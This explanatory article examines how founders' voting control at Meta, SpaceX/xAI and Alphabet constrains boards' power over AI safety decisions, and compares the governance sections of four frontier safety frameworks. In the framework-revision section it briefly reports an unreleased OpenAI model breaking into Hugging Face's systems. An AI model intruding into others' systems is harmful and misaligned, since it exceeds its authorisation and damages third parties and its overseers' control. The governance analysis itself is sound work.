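# Founder voting control and board oversight of AI safety at Meta, xAI and Alphabet

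## How shares, boards and AI safety frameworks work

A company's shareholders elect a board of directors to direct its affairs. The board appoints the chief executive and can overrule or dismiss them. In most large companies, the board can generally use these powers because no single shareholder has enough votes to punish the directors for doing so. Three companies that develop some of the most capable AI models are exceptions. Mark Zuckerberg holds most of the votes at Meta, the owner of Facebook and Instagram. Elon Musk holds most of the votes at SpaceX, the rocket company that bought the AI developer xAI in February 2026. At Alphabet, Google's parent company, the founders Larry Page and Sergey Brin together hold a majority.

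If Meta's directors concluded that a new model was too dangerous to release and Zuckerberg, its founder and chief executive, disagreed, they could overrule him, but he could then replace them. Musk is in the same position at SpaceX. Alphabet's chief executive, Sundar Pichai, is not a founder and cannot replace the directors, but Page and Brin can, and both sit on the board.

### What directors do, and who can remove them

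Most large American companies are incorporated in Delaware, so this section starts with its rules, though other states' codes can differ in detail. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 141. Board of directors*, the board manages the company's business or directs the people who manage it, unless the charter, the company's founding document, assigns that job to someone else. Directors decide by majority vote. They can also delegate nearly all their powers to a committee, so a board could lawfully give two or three of its members the final decision on AI releases. Directors owe the company and its shareholders legal duties of loyalty and care, called fiduciary duties. Judges otherwise defer to directors' business decisions, a policy the state describes in *The Delaware Way*.

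A company's officers, rather than its directors, run it from day to day, and the chief executive is the most senior officer. Alphabet's board, for instance, has quarterly meetings. The bylaws, a company's internal rules, may set how it chooses its officers; if they don't, the board decides.

Shareholders elect the directors, normally once a year, and each share carries one vote unless the charter provides otherwise. Between elections, the holders of a majority of the votes can remove any or all directors, with or without cause, subject to two main exceptions. If directors serve staggered terms of two or three years, shareholders need cause to remove them, unless the charter waives that protection. The second exception protects directors elected by a minority under cumulative voting, which lets shareholders give all their votes to one candidate. Alphabet has no staggered terms. All its directors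 stand for election every year, and shareholders can remove them without cause, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026).

Shareholders can also remove directors quickly. Under the part of the Delaware Code that begins with *§ 211. Meetings of stockholders*, shareholders with enough votes to pass a measure at a meeting can instead pass it by signing a document, without prior notice. Unless the charter rules this out, one person with more than half the votes can replace the entire board this way.

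Even a majority shareholder cannot directly choose the chief executive. Shareholders of one Delaware company tried to give themselves this power through a bylaw that let them remove officers over the board's objection. The Court of Chancery, the state's business court, struck the bylaw down because it would have unduly interfered with the directors' right to manage, as the law firm Richards, Layton & Finger's *Gorman v. Salamone* (2015) explains. A shareholder who wants a different chief executive, or a different decision about a product, has to change the directors first and then have the new directors act.

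Both steps occurred in a dispute at Market Basket, a New England grocery chain, which Laster (2026) decided for the same court in *DSM HoldCo, Inc. v. Demoulas*. Arthur Demoulas was chief executive and owned about 28% of the stock. His three sisters owned a little over 20% each. Over roughly five years the sisters replaced his allies on the five-member board until three outsiders formed a majority, and in 2025 those three suspended Demoulas and later dismissed him. The directors asked the court to confirm that they had acted validly, and it did, even though Demoulas had proved that he ran the business well. The case shows the ordinary chain of authority, from shareholders to directors to chief executive. Because shareholders are at the top of that chain, Demoulas could have chosen the directors himself if he had held 60% of the votes instead of 28%.

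### Votes without ownership

A founder can hold 60% of a company's votes while owning less than 60% of the company. Under the Delaware Code's *§ 151. Classes and series of stock; redemption; rights*, Delaware companies can issue classes of shares with full, limited or no voting powers. Companies with dual-class shares use this to give insiders more votes per share than the public. Insiders' shares typically carry ten votes each to the public's one, and at some companies they carry twenty, according to *SpaceX said to weigh dual-class IPO shares to empower Musk* (Gould and Ludlow, 2026).

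A hypothetical company, Quillon, has 1,000,000 shares. The founder holds 200,000 of them, with ten votes each, and the public holds the other 800,000, with one vote each. The founder therefore has 2,000,000 of the 2,800,000 votes, or 71%, while owning 20% of the company.

In general, let a fraction *e* of the shares carry *k* votes each and the rest one vote. The first group has *ke* votes for every 1 − *e* votes in the second, so its part of the total is

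*ke* / (*ke* + 1 − *e*).

If a founder owns a fraction *e* of the company in shares with *k* votes each, and all other shares have one vote, the founder holds a majority of the votes when *ke* > 1 − *e*, or *e* > 1/(*k* + 1). With ordinary shares, *k* is 1 and the founder must own more than half the company. With ten votes per share, the founder needs more than 1/11 of the company, about 9.1%, and with twenty, more than 1/21, about 4.8%. American stock exchanges don't limit *k*.

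Suppose Quillon's founder sells half of the 200,000 shares. Most dual-class companies let a founder convert ten-vote shares into ordinary ones before selling them. Bebchuk and Kastiel (2019), in *The Perils of Small-Minority Controllers*, found such a clause at 92% of the 122 American dual-class companies they examined. The buyers therefore get one vote a share, and the founder keeps 10% of the company and 1,000,000 of the 1,900,000 votes, or 52.6%. The founder still has voting control, meaning enough votes to decide the election of directors whatever the other shareholders want, but selling another 10,000 shares would reduce the founder's portion of the votes to 49.7%.

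Conversion can also give a founder control when someone else sells. Suppose the founder had started with only 100,000 ten-vote shares and an early investor had held the other 100,000, giving each 35.7% of the votes. When the investor sells and those shares convert to ordinary shares, the founder's voting power rises to the same 52.6% without the founder buying anything.

Non-voting shares loosen the limit much further. Return to the founder with 10% of Quillon and 52.6% of the votes. The company creates a class of shares with no vote and gives every shareholder one of them for each share already held. There are now 2,000,000 shares, but still only 1,900,000 votes. The founder sells all 100,000 of the new shares, comes down to 5% of the company, and has exactly as many votes as before. If Quillon had handed out nine non-voting shares for each existing one, the founder could have gone down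 to 1%. (The formula still holds, but *e* is now the founder's fraction of the *voting* shares, which has stopped being the same thing as the founder's fraction of the company.)

When Snap, the owner of Snapchat, went public in 2017, it sold only non-voting shares. Bebchuk and Kastiel calculate that its two founders, who then owned about 36% of the company, could reduce their combined stake to 2.8% and still hold a majority of the votes. Non-voting shares also let a company pay people in stock without diluting anyone's votes. Alphabet's Class C shares carry no vote at its annual meeting, and in 2026 Alphabet asked shareholders to add 200 million of them to its stock plan.

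Some founding families have no extra votes per share but keep control through other provisions in the company's charter. The New York Times Company's charter gives a class of shares held by the controlling family the right to elect 70% of the directors, though the family owns less than 11% of the company. A quarter of the companies in Bebchuk and Kastiel's sample had a provision of this general kind. A person can also legally count as a controlling stockholder with less than half the votes. The Delaware Code's rules on conflicts of interest include a person who has a third of the votes and managerial authority, if the two together give that person power like that of a majority holder.

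Bebchuk and Kastiel object to these structures because of the incentives they create. A founder who owns 5% of a company but holds most of its votes cannot be voted out, and bears only five cents of every dollar that a bad decision costs shareholders. A founder who owns 60% is equally secure but bears 60 cents. The argument is persuasive about losses to shareholders but less so about AI safety, where much of the possible harm would fall on people outside the company. Unless lawsuits, regulators or customers make the company bear the cost of that harm, a 60% owner has hardly more financial reason to consider it than a 5% owner.

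### Private owners and controlled companies

A founder who owns most of a company needs none of these arrangements. With 51% of the shares in a private company, one whose shares do not trade on an exchange, a founder can elect every director using ordinary one-vote shares. The exchanges' rules about who may sit on the board also do not apply.

A contract can limit the control that a majority of votes gives the owner of a private company. Eldon Klaassen founded Allegro, a Texas software company, and still held about 70% of it after selling a stake to two investment funds in 2007. On votes alone, he could have filled most of the board. But he had agreed to share that power, as Laster (2013) recounted in *Klaassen v. Allegro Development Corporation*. The charter gave the funds up to three seats of their own, and a separate agreement required the funds' approval of the outside directors. In 2012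 the board dismissed Klaassen as chief executive. He later used his majority to remove directors by written consent, and Laster upheld the removal of one of them, but Klaassen did not get his job back.

Companies that do list their shares on the New York Stock Exchange or Nasdaq normally need a majority of independent directors, meaning directors without certain ties to the company, such as a job there. A "controlled company", in which one person or group holds more than half the votes for directors, is exempt from this rule and from the usual requirements for independent directors to set executives' pay and select candidates for the board. It must still have an independent audit committee, which oversees the accounts. Weil's *Requirements for Public Company Boards* (2026), a law firm's chart of the rules, adds that it must also hold executive sessions, at which directors meet without management.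 A controlled company may choose to follow the ordinary rules, but the controller's votes still elect all the directors, including the independent ones.

### Safety frameworks and the five powers of a board

A frontier safety framework is a document in which an AI developer explains how it assesses severe risks from its most capable models and how it decides whether to develop or release them. Typically, the risks are that a model could help someone build a biological weapon or carry out a major cyberattack, or that people could lose control of the model. A framework usually describes the warning signs to test for, the safeguards the company will add if a model shows them, and who in the company makes the decision. Meta, xAI and Google have all published one. Legally, a framework is a company policy that ranks below the charter and bylaws, and the company can normally rewrite it.

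The power a framework gives the board depends a good deal on the verb it uses to describe the board's role. A board may have any of five powers over a safety decision, and these differ most clearly in what happens if the directors do nothing.

| Power | What the directors can do | If they do nothing |
|---|---|---|
| To be informed | Receive reports on a model's risks and on what management has decided | Management's decision stands |
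| To review | Question the evidence and give an opinion, which management may reject | Management's decision stands |
| To approve beforehand | Refuse a consent without which the release cannot go ahead | The model stays unreleased |
| To reverse afterwards | Order management to undo or change its decision | Management's decision stands |
| To dismiss the decision-maker | Remove the chief executive or another officer | The officer stays in place |

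Information comes first because the other four powers are of little use without it, and most of it comes from the people the board is supposed to oversee. The Delaware Code reasonably protects directors who rely in good faith on what officers tell them, but this also means that directors run little legal risk by accepting a reassuring report. An officer may also refuse to report. Market Basket's board first dismissed Arthur Demoulas in 2014, saying that he would not supply information or meet its members. According to Laster, Demoulas responded with an employee walkout and a customer boycott that nearly bankrupted the chain, and he returned as chief executive after he and his sisters bought out the relatives behind his dismissal.

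The power to approve a release and the power to reverse one put the burden on different people. If a release needs the board's approval, a chief executive in a hurry has to persuade the directors. If the board can only reverse the decision, the directors have to find out about it, agree that it was wrong, and act against a product that may already have paying customers. A reversal can also come too late to work. A company can switch off a model that runs on its own servers, but it cannot recall one whose weights, the numbers that make up the trained model, it has published for anyone to download.

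Under Delaware law, a board that directs the company's whole business can already reverse a product launch and dismiss the person who ordered it. A framework stating that the board can reverse a decision therefore gives the directors no new legal power. It can add procedure, by requiring an officer to bring the matter to the board and setting a point at which the directors are expected to have a view.

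The fifth power, to dismiss the chief executive, ordinarily enforces the other four, since a chief executive who ignores the board can expect to lose the job. At Meta and SpaceX, the directors could remove Zuckerberg or Musk as chief executive, but either man would keep his votes and could elect directors who would reappoint him. Alphabet's directors could dismiss Pichai without fear that he would replace them, but they would still need Page and Brin to accept the decision.

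## Who holds the votes at Meta, SpaceX and Alphabet

Meta and SpaceX each have a single controller, while Alphabet's two founders have a majority only if they vote together. All three companies have dual-class shares, with ten votes on each Class B share and one on each Class A share. SpaceX's charter also has clauses that protect Musk by name.

### Meta

Mark Zuckerberg, Meta's founder, chairman and chief executive, holds about 61% of the votes, nearly all of them through Class B shares. All shareholders vote together on every seat, so he can elect the whole board on his own.

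Meta's board election in May 2026 shows how little the votes outside Class B matter. Meta's *Current Report (Form 8-K)* (2026) gives the results for the twelve winning candidates. The businessman John Elkann had the least support, with 4.11 billion votes in favour and 859 million withheld. Class B shares had 3.42 billion votes at the meeting. If all of those went to Elkann, he kept his seat even though about 56% of the other votes were withheld and only 687 million were in his favour.

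All twelve of Meta's directors serve until the next annual meeting, and Zuckerberg can remove any of them before then without giving a reason. If they dismissed him as chief executive, he would need to replace only seven of them to get the job back.

### SpaceX and xAI

Musk founded xAI in 2023 as a private company. On 28 March 2025 it acquired X Holdings, the owner of the social network X, formerly Twitter. On 2 February 2026 SpaceX acquired xAI's parent company, X.AI Holdings. These dates come from SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its public share offering that June. SpaceX accounted for both mergers as deals between companies under common control. xAI has therefore become part of a listed company without a change of controller.

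News reports now call the AI business SpaceXAI. SpaceX's board oversees it, and if the subsidiary has its own directors, SpaceX, as the owner, can replace them.

After SpaceX's share sale, 82.3% is the better figure for the share of votes Musk could actually cast. The prospectus's cover gives 82.4%, or 82.3% if the banks running the sale took up their option on extra shares, and SpaceX later announced that they had done so in full. The prospectus's ownership table gives higher figures, 85.1% before the sale and 84.4% after it, because it includes 350 million Class B shares that he had options to buy. The apparent fall from 85.1% to 82.3% is therefore mostly due to the different counting method.

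He has these votes with about 46% of the shares. That 46% includes 1.3 billion restricted Class B shares that vest only if he meets performance and other conditions. He can vote these shares before they vest, and they carry about a fifth of all the votes in the company.

With 82% of the votes, Musk would control the board under ordinary rules. SpaceX's *Restated Certificate of Formation*, the charter it filed in Texas in June 2026, also lets Class B holders, voting separately, elect 51% of the directors, rounded up to a whole number. On a board of eight, they would elect five. All voting shareholders together elect the rest, and Musk has a majority of those votes too.

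Class B shareholders can elect most of SpaceX's board as long as any Class B share exists. Musk therefore needs only a majority of the Class B shares to choose most of the directors. With ordinary ten-vote shares, he would need to own 9.1% of the company. Other people own about 384 million Class B shares. If they kept them, Musk could sell all his shares except a slightly larger number of Class B shares and still choose most of the directors while owning about 3% of SpaceX.

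SpaceX's charter also provides that Musk, if willing, "shall serve as Chairman of the Board and Chief Executive Officer". As long as Class B shares exist, nobody can remove him as director, chair or chief executive without a majority of the Class B votes. The charter requires this vote in addition to any approval the board must give, so Musk's consent is necessary to dismiss him as chief executive but may not be sufficient. The headline of Deccan Chronicle's *Only Elon Musk Can Fire Elon Musk From SpaceX, Filing Shows*, a Reuters story about a draft of the prospectus, is therefore nearly right.

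This is a real difference from Meta, where a dismissed Zuckerberg would be out of the job until he had replaced the directors. SpaceX's directors cannot dismiss Musk even briefly, because their vote has no effect until he agrees to it. They do keep the power to overrule him. Under SpaceX's *Amended and Restated Bylaws* (2026) the chief executive works "subject to the control of the Board", and a majority of directors can call a board meeting at 24 hours' notice. A board that stopped one of Musk's product launches would be acting within its powers, but he could remove the directors responsible by signing a document, with no meeting and no notice. (The bylaws let the board set the date for deciding who may sign, up to ten days ahead, so directors who saw the removal coming might gain a few days.)

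A merger with Tesla, Musk's electric-car company, could change SpaceX's shareholdings. In October, Dow (2026) reported in *Tesla and SpaceX take first step towards merger, would dilute all shareholders* that both boards had formed special committees to explore one. The companies had not settled terms by 3 December, according to EconoTimes' *Tesla Shareholders Reelect Denholm as SpaceX Deal Terms Stay Unsettled* (2026).

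Musk would probably keep control of SpaceX after a merger with Tesla paid for in Class A shares. Under its charter, SpaceX can issue new Class B shares, which carry ten votes each, only to Musk and certain relatives, trusts and other entities connected to him, so Tesla's other shareholders could not get them. The charter also caps the number of Class A shares. If SpaceX issued all the remaining Class A shares and Musk received none, he would still have about 57% of the votes and elect most of the board through his Class B shares.

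### Alphabet

Larry Page had 27.4% of Alphabet's votes in April 2026 and Sergey Brin had 25.3%, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting* (2026), an analysis of the company's filings. Together the two founders had 52.7%. John Hennessy, a former president of Stanford University, chairs the board.

Sundar Pichai, Alphabet's chief executive, has almost no votes. The company's fourteen directors and executive officers together held 54.3% of the votes, but the twelve who are not founders, including Pichai, held only about 1.6%. Unlike Zuckerberg and Musk, Pichai does not have voting control of the company he runs.

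Page and Brin can remove Alphabet's directors, as Zuckerberg can remove Meta's, as long as the two of them agree. It is less clear what would happen if they disagreed, for example if the board blocked a model that Pichai wanted to release, and Page wanted to remove the directors but Brin thought the board was right.

To remove a director between annual meetings, Page would need a majority of all existing votes, including those of shareholders who don't take part. Without Brin's support, he is 22.6 percentage points short. Shareholders other than the two founders hold 47.3% of the votes, but at the June 2026 meeting they cast only about 34.5% of the total. At that turnout, Page would need about two-thirds of the votes they cast. Brin would need about 72% to remove a director without Page's support. Neither could make up the difference with one or two allies, since BlackRock, the largest outside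 shareholder that Alphabet discloses, had 2.5%. Brin wouldn't need to vote against a removal Page proposed, because abstaining would leave Page just as far short of a majority.

Defeating a candidate at the annual election is easier. A candidate needs a majority of the votes present, so Page could defeat one if about 47% of the other votes cast also went against the candidate. Brin would need about 53%. But a sitting director who loses an uncontested election only has to offer to resign, and the board's governance committee then reviews the offer.

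So if Alphabet's founders disagreed, its board would have much more freedom than Meta's or SpaceX's ever has. It could overrule or dismiss Pichai, and the directors would probably keep their seats even if one founder objected.

How much this matters depends on how likely Brin and Page are to split, and the voting record gives little sign that they will. In the 2026 election, Hennessy drew the most votes against any candidate, 1.83 billion. Brin had about 3.6 billion votes and Page about 3.9 billion, so neither can have cast all his votes against any of the ten candidates, including the other founder. This is weak evidence of how they would behave in a dispute over a dangerous model, because an uncontested election gives them little to disagree about.

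### Who can remove whom, and how fast

Meta and Alphabet are Delaware companies, so holders of a majority of the votes can replace directors without a meeting by signing a written consent, unless the company's charter forbids it. SpaceX is a Texas company, and its charter expressly grants the same right.

| | Meta | SpaceX | Alphabet |
|---|---|---|---|
| Who can remove a director? | Zuckerberg | Musk, through Class B for most seats and through his overall majority for the rest | Page and Brin together, or one of them with broad outside support |
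| How fast? | At once by written consent, unless the charter bars it; otherwise at a meeting, at the latest the next annual one | At once by written consent; Musk can also call a special meeting | At once by written consent, unless the charter bars it; otherwise at a meeting, at the latest the next annual one |
| Who can remove the chief executive? | The board | The board, but only if the Class B holders, meaning Musk, also agree | The board |
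| How fast? | As soon as the directors can meet and vote | Only once Musk has consented | As soon as the directors can meet and vote |
| Can the chief executive then replace the directors? | Yes | Yes | No |

For a safety decision, the speed at which the founder can act mostly affects how long the directors can delay a release. If they block one, the delay may last only a few hours if the founder can act by written consent, but weeks or months if the founder has to wait for a meeting. The directors can use a longer delay to explain themselves to regulators and the public.

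None of this control is strictly permanent, since founders can sell shares. Suppose a founder has *F* of a company's *T* votes and sells *x* ten-vote shares, which become one-vote shares in the buyers' hands. The founder loses 10*x* votes and the company's total falls by 9*x*. The founder keeps a majority as long as

*F* − 10*x* > (*T* − 9*x*) / 2, or *x* < (*F* − *T*/2) / 5.5.

Zuckerberg could sell about 111 million shares, a third of his Class B holding, before losing his majority. Musk could sell nearly three-quarters of his Class B shares before losing his overall majority, and would still elect most of the board afterwards. Page and Brin together could sell only about 70 million shares, some 9% of their combined holding, before falling below half. Sales by other Class B holders would raise the founders' percentage, as would any fall in the number of Class A shares. But Alphabet is the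 only one of the three companies where a fairly ordinary sale, perhaps by a founder raising money for another project, could end majority control.

### The votes on equal voting rights

Shareholders at Meta and Alphabet voted in 2026 on proposals against the companies' unequal voting structures. The proposal at Alphabet was for the company to move to one vote per share within seven years.

At Meta, the proposal on the dual-class structure got 26.4% support, with 1.31 billion votes in favour, 3.65 billion against and 8 million abstaining. At Alphabet, support was 31.10%, up from 30.63% in 2025, according to *Alphabet's 2026 annual meeting*, which takes its totals from the company's 8-K filing.

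These percentages are a poor measure of what other shareholders want, because the vote totals include the founders' votes. Even if every vote outside Class B had favoured the proposals, support would have reached only 31% at Meta and 32% at Alphabet.

Neither company publishes results by class of share, so one has to estimate how everyone else voted. For Alphabet the calculation runs as follows:

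- Shareholders cast about 12,370 million votes on the proposal, counting abstentions. About 3,847 million were in favour and 8,503 million against.
- Class B shares carry 8,358 million votes. The estimate assumes that their holders cast every one of them, and cast them against the proposal, as the board recommended.
- Taking those votes out leaves 4,013 million, of which 3,847 million were in favour and about 145 million against.
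- Support outside Class B was therefore 3,847 / 4,013, or 95.9%.

The assumption is reasonable for the directors and officers, who hold 92.2% of the Class B shares, because the board opposed the proposal. It is less certain for the owners of the other 7.8%, who might have favored equal voting or not voted. If they had all voted for the proposal, more of the "for" votes would have come from Class B, and support among Class A votes would drop to about 80%. So the 96% figure could be considerably too high, but the true figure is unlikely to be anywhere near half.

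The same method gives about 85% at Meta. Here the 8-K states how many Class B shares were at the meeting, so the estimate has to assume only that their holders voted against. On the matching assumption that they all voted for Zuckerberg as a director, he got 79% of the other votes. Many shareholders, it seems, are content to have him on the board and would still like the power to remove him. (Proposals on AI oversight also failed at both companies, but on the same reckoning those lacked a majority even among the other shareholders.)

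Alphabet's board opposed equal voting, arguing that the current structure gives the company strategic flexibility and that other safeguards apply. Class B shareholders had enough votes to block the change on their own.

SpaceX has not yet faced such a vote. Its bylaws treat the 2026 annual meeting as already held, and its prospectus lists the conditions for putting a shareholder proposal on a later ballot. A shareholder, or a group acting together, must have held $1 million of voting shares, or 3% of them, for at least six months, and must solicit the holders of at least 67% of the votes. Shareholders other than Musk together hold less than 18% of the votes, so anyone proposing to end his control would have to solicit his vote as well.

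## What the safety frameworks let a board decide

OpenAI's safety framework gives its board the clearest published right to overturn a management decision about an AI model. OpenAI has no controlling founder, because a nonprofit, the OpenAI Foundation, appoints its directors. The framework is still a useful comparison because Meta, xAI and Google could each adopt the same wording.

### OpenAI's reversal right

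OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* sets two levels of dangerous capability. A model at the "High" level needs adequate safeguards before release, and a model at the "Critical" level needs them during development as well. Appendix B covers who decides whether the safeguards are good enough.

OpenAI's internal Safety Advisory Group studies the test results and makes a recommendation. The chief executive or a designee then makes the final decision and can accept any remaining risk. OpenAI's leadership appoints the group's members for one-year terms and can decide without the group.

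The board's Safety and Security Committee has "visibility into processes", can review decisions, and can require reports from management. The full board may, "where necessary", reverse a decision or order a different course of action. This power to reverse is a board reversal right, meaning a stated right of a board or board committee to overturn a management decision on the safety of a model.

The right applies to any decision under the framework, so the board could stop a release or order more safeguards during training. It could also order the release of a model that management wanted to hold back, because nothing in the wording limits reversals to more cautious decisions. But Appendix B has no rule on when management must tell the committee about a decision, and it doesn't require a release to wait while the directors consider it.

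Suppose the advisory group recommends on a Monday that OpenAI hold back a model, and the chief executive approves its release for Thursday anyway. The framework allows this. The committee's members learn of the disagreement only if they have asked for such reports or somebody tells them. If they find out on Wednesday, they can demand the evidence, but under Appendix B only the full board can overrule the chief executive. The model goes out on Thursday unless the board does so or the chief executive agrees to wait.

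Zico Kolter, the Carnegie Mellon University professor who chairs the committee, testified at trial that it had twice formally asked management for a delay. The decision remains with management after such a request, but managers have good reason to take it seriously because the committee belongs to a board that can reverse their decisions.

OpenAI has described the committee as more powerful elsewhere. In September 2024 it announced that the committee, along with the full board, could delay a release until the company had dealt with safety concerns. When OpenAI restructured in October 2025, it agreed with Delaware's attorney general that the committee could halt a release. Appendix B gives the committee itself neither power, so anyone who read only the framework would underestimate the committee's authority.

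A committee also needs members who can judge the evidence. In September 2026 the alignment researcher Paul Christiano joined the Foundation's board and the committee. In *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board*, Christiano (2026) wrote that the AI industry, including OpenAI, was not on track to reduce the risk of losing control of AI to an acceptable level. A director with that view seems more likely than most to question a reassuring report.

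### A framework under revision

OpenAI released the current version of its framework on 15 April 2025 in *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025). By August 2026, an unreleased OpenAI model had broken into the systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, and another, Astra, had shown signs of Critical hacking ability. OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) that it would "evolve" the framework in response. Axios' *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face* (2026) described the change as a rewrite already in progress.

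OpenAI's April 2025 framework still appears to be in force. On 1 September, OpenAI classed Astra as its first Critical model in *Path to Astra* and linked to the 2025 framework as the standard it had applied. OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026), a safety report published on 17 November, keeps the same categories and levels. OpenAI had said in the 2025 text that it expected to update the framework before any of its models became Critical, but Astra reached that level before an update was made.

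Outsiders can't tell what the board did during these months. OpenAI paused one kind of training for two weeks on models it intended to release, and put its largest planned training run of that kind on hold. Later it held back a new model, GPT-6.1 Astra, which it said "didn't quite meet the bar", according to CBS News' *OpenAI holds off on releasing new model over safety concerns* (2026). In its account of the training pause, OpenAI wrote only that "we" slowed down, without mentioning the board or the committee. The directors may have pressed for the pause or heard about it afterwards.

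OpenAI wrote a second framework to meet legal requirements, mainly those in California's Transparency in Frontier AI Act (SB 53) and the European Union's code of practice for general-purpose AI. OpenAI (2026) introduced this second framework on 28 May and called the *Preparedness Framework* the "foundation" of its approach to the most serious risks.

The board has a smaller role in OpenAI's legal document, the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The company's legal department runs the process for changing the text and presents material updates to the Safety and Security Committee "for oversight", but the updates do not need the committee's approval. For European purposes, the directors of a subsidiary, OpenAI Ireland Limited, oversee the risks. The document refers readers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for more detail on who decides about releases.

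### Meta, xAI and Google

At Meta, either of two employees can approve a model for release. Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework*, now in its second version, names the Chief AI Officer and the Director of Alignment and Risk, whom the Chief AI Officer supervises. Either one can instead ask for more tests or require more safeguards. (A later passage makes every deployment subject to the Chief AI Officer's approval, so the director's consent alone may not be enough.)

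The same two people rate a model's risk before Meta adds any safeguards, and that rating determines which safeguards the model needs. They also receive employees' reports that Meta has broken its framework, so a complaint that the Chief AI Officer approved a model too early would go to that officer, among others.

The accountability section of Meta's framework has one sentence about the board, which gives it oversight of the company's "product and regulatory compliance". This is narrower than oversight of safety decisions. A Chief AI Officer could run every required test, read the results too optimistically, and approve a dangerous model without breaking a rule, so directors who checked only for compliance would find nothing wrong.

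xAI does not name anyone who decides. Under the framework that xAI (2026) put into effect on 30 June, the company will release a model only if it finds the risks acceptable, and the final decision reflects "an overall judgment based on all the available evidence". The framework doesn't identify whose judgment this is. xAI does assign "risk owners" to reduce particular risks and watch for incidents, but it doesn't give their names or positions, or any power to stop a release.

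The governance section of xAI's framework is a single paragraph. xAI says there that it has internal governance structures, including legal and compliance reviews, designed to comply with the law and carry out the framework. It does not mention xAI's or SpaceX's board in the section.

This paragraph is almost word for word the same as the one that opens the equivalent section of OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published a month earlier. OpenAI's section then lists the legal entities responsible in America and Europe, assigns oversight to a named board, and refers to Appendix B. xAI's section does none of this. xAI has signed the safety chapter of the European code, which asks companies to assign oversight of the most serious risks to a supervisory body, so it may have named one in documents it has not published.

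An earlier xAI framework, from August 2025, required a model to be dishonest less than half the time on a benchmark called MASK before release. This limit was very lenient, but a director with no technical training could have asked for the score and checked it against the rule. The 2026 text contains no numerical limit, so a director who thought a release broke the framework would have to argue about what "acceptable" means.

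Google relies on internal councils. The February 2025 version of its Frontier Safety Framework, since revised, set warning thresholds for dangerous capabilities. When a model reached one, corporate bodies would review and approve the response plan. Google's examples were Google DeepMind's AGI Safety Council and Responsibility and Safety Council, and Google's own Trust & Safety Compliance Council.

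A model that had reached a dangerous capability could not go on general release until a governance body accepted the case that it was safe. In one respect this is a stronger check than OpenAI's reversal right, because the model stays unreleased if the council does nothing. But executives lead the two DeepMind councils, and whoever appointed those executives can presumably replace them. The February 2025 text gives Alphabet's directors no part in the decision. Any influence they have comes through the board's own bodies, such as its Risk and Compliance Committee.

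The table compares what the governance passages of the four frameworks give each board.

| | OpenAI | Meta | xAI | Google (February 2025) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Who decides on a release? | The chief executive or a designated person | The Chief AI Officer or the Director of Alignment and Risk | Nobody named | Internal councils |
| Can the board demand information? | Yes, through its committee | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
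| Can the board review decisions? | Yes, through its committee | Only general oversight of compliance | Not stated | Not stated |
| Must the board approve beforehand? | No | No | No | No, but an internal council must |
| Can the board reverse a decision? | Yes, "where necessary" | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |
| Can the board dismiss the decision-maker? | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated |

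The last row is the least informative, because a safety framework hardly needs to repeat a power that directors have under company law. More importantly, none of the four companies requires its board's consent before a release, so even OpenAI's directors have to take the initiative.

### What a written right adds to company law

Company law already lets Meta's directors stop a release, so copying OpenAI's clause into Meta's framework would give them no new legal power. The clause could make a small difference at SpaceX and Alphabet, where subsidiaries develop the models. xAI's framework comes from xAI LLC, and SpaceX's directors would have to stop a model by instructing or replacing the people who run that subsidiary. Managers of a wholly owned subsidiary will usually obey such an instruction, but naming SpaceX's board in xAI's framework would settle before an emergency whose order counts.

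A written right can also help directors learn more. Directors of a Delaware company are already entitled to see its records for purposes related to their role, but they have to know what to ask for. OpenAI promises to document the reports its advisory group receives and the group's reasoning, and the committee can demand those documents. But if the chief executive decides without the group, there may be no recommendation to demand.

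The directors also depend on managers to tell the truth. OpenAI's board cited a lack of candour when it dismissed Altman in November 2023, a few days before he returned. In 2026 Mira Murati, the company's former chief technology officer, testified in Musk's lawsuit against Altman that Altman had told her the legal team had cleared a model to skip review by an internal safety board before release. She said she did not believe he was telling the truth, according to Harrison Dupré (2026), in *Under Threat of Perjury, OpenAI's Former CTO Is Admitting Some Very Interesting Stuff*. The safety board was separate from the company's board of directors, but a director who relies on an executive's word that staff followed the process is in much the same position as Murati was.

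SB 53 gives directors one source of information that doesn't depend on the framework. It requires large AI developers to let employees report catastrophic risks anonymously, and to share those reports with their officers and directors at least once a quarter. This could matter a good deal at Meta, whose framework sends such reports to the two people who approve releases and doesn't mention the directors. But directors may wait up to a quarter to see a warning, and a model could be in wide use by then.

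Procedure is where a written right could add most, and where OpenAI's adds least. Three rules would help directors who are otherwise likely to hear about a decision too late:

- Management tells the committee about every planned release of a high-risk model a fixed number of days ahead.
- It reports any decision that goes against the safety staff's recommendation.
- The release waits until the committee has replied.

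The last rule would turn a power to reverse into something close to a power to approve. None of the three is in Appendix B.

Publicity is a more modest benefit. Because OpenAI has told the public which committee oversees safety, people know whom to question. Korbak, Wang and Balesni, three safety researchers whom OpenAI had dismissed, addressed an open letter, *OpenAI cannot make AI safe on its own*, to the committee and other bodies. They wrote that they were appealing to the committee because it held "oversight responsibility for safety at OpenAI", and warned that their dismissals had made former colleagues afraid to raise concerns. An xAI employee in the same situation could write to SpaceX's directors, but could not cite any line in xAI's framework that makes safety the directors' responsibility.

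The benefit would be larger if OpenAI also had to publish what the committee does. The framework requires OpenAI to disclose its reasons for major deployment decisions, but not whether the committee objected. Christiano wrote that the world should judge AI developers by "externally verifiable behavior and results", but outsiders can hardly judge the committee that way when its requests to management may stay private.

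California's SB 53 requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, and the state's attorney general can seek up to $1 million for each violation. The law also forbids materially false statements about how a developer manages catastrophic risk or complies with its framework. If the framework gives the board a right to decide, managers who ignore the board could therefore be breaking the law as well as risking dismissal.

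OpenAI has designated the *Frontier Governance Framework* as its framework under SB 53, but the right to reverse decisions is in the *Preparedness Framework*. The *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to Appendix B of the *Preparedness Framework* for "additional detail". The attorney general could argue that this reference makes the appendix binding too, and OpenAI could reply that it cites the appendix only for detail.

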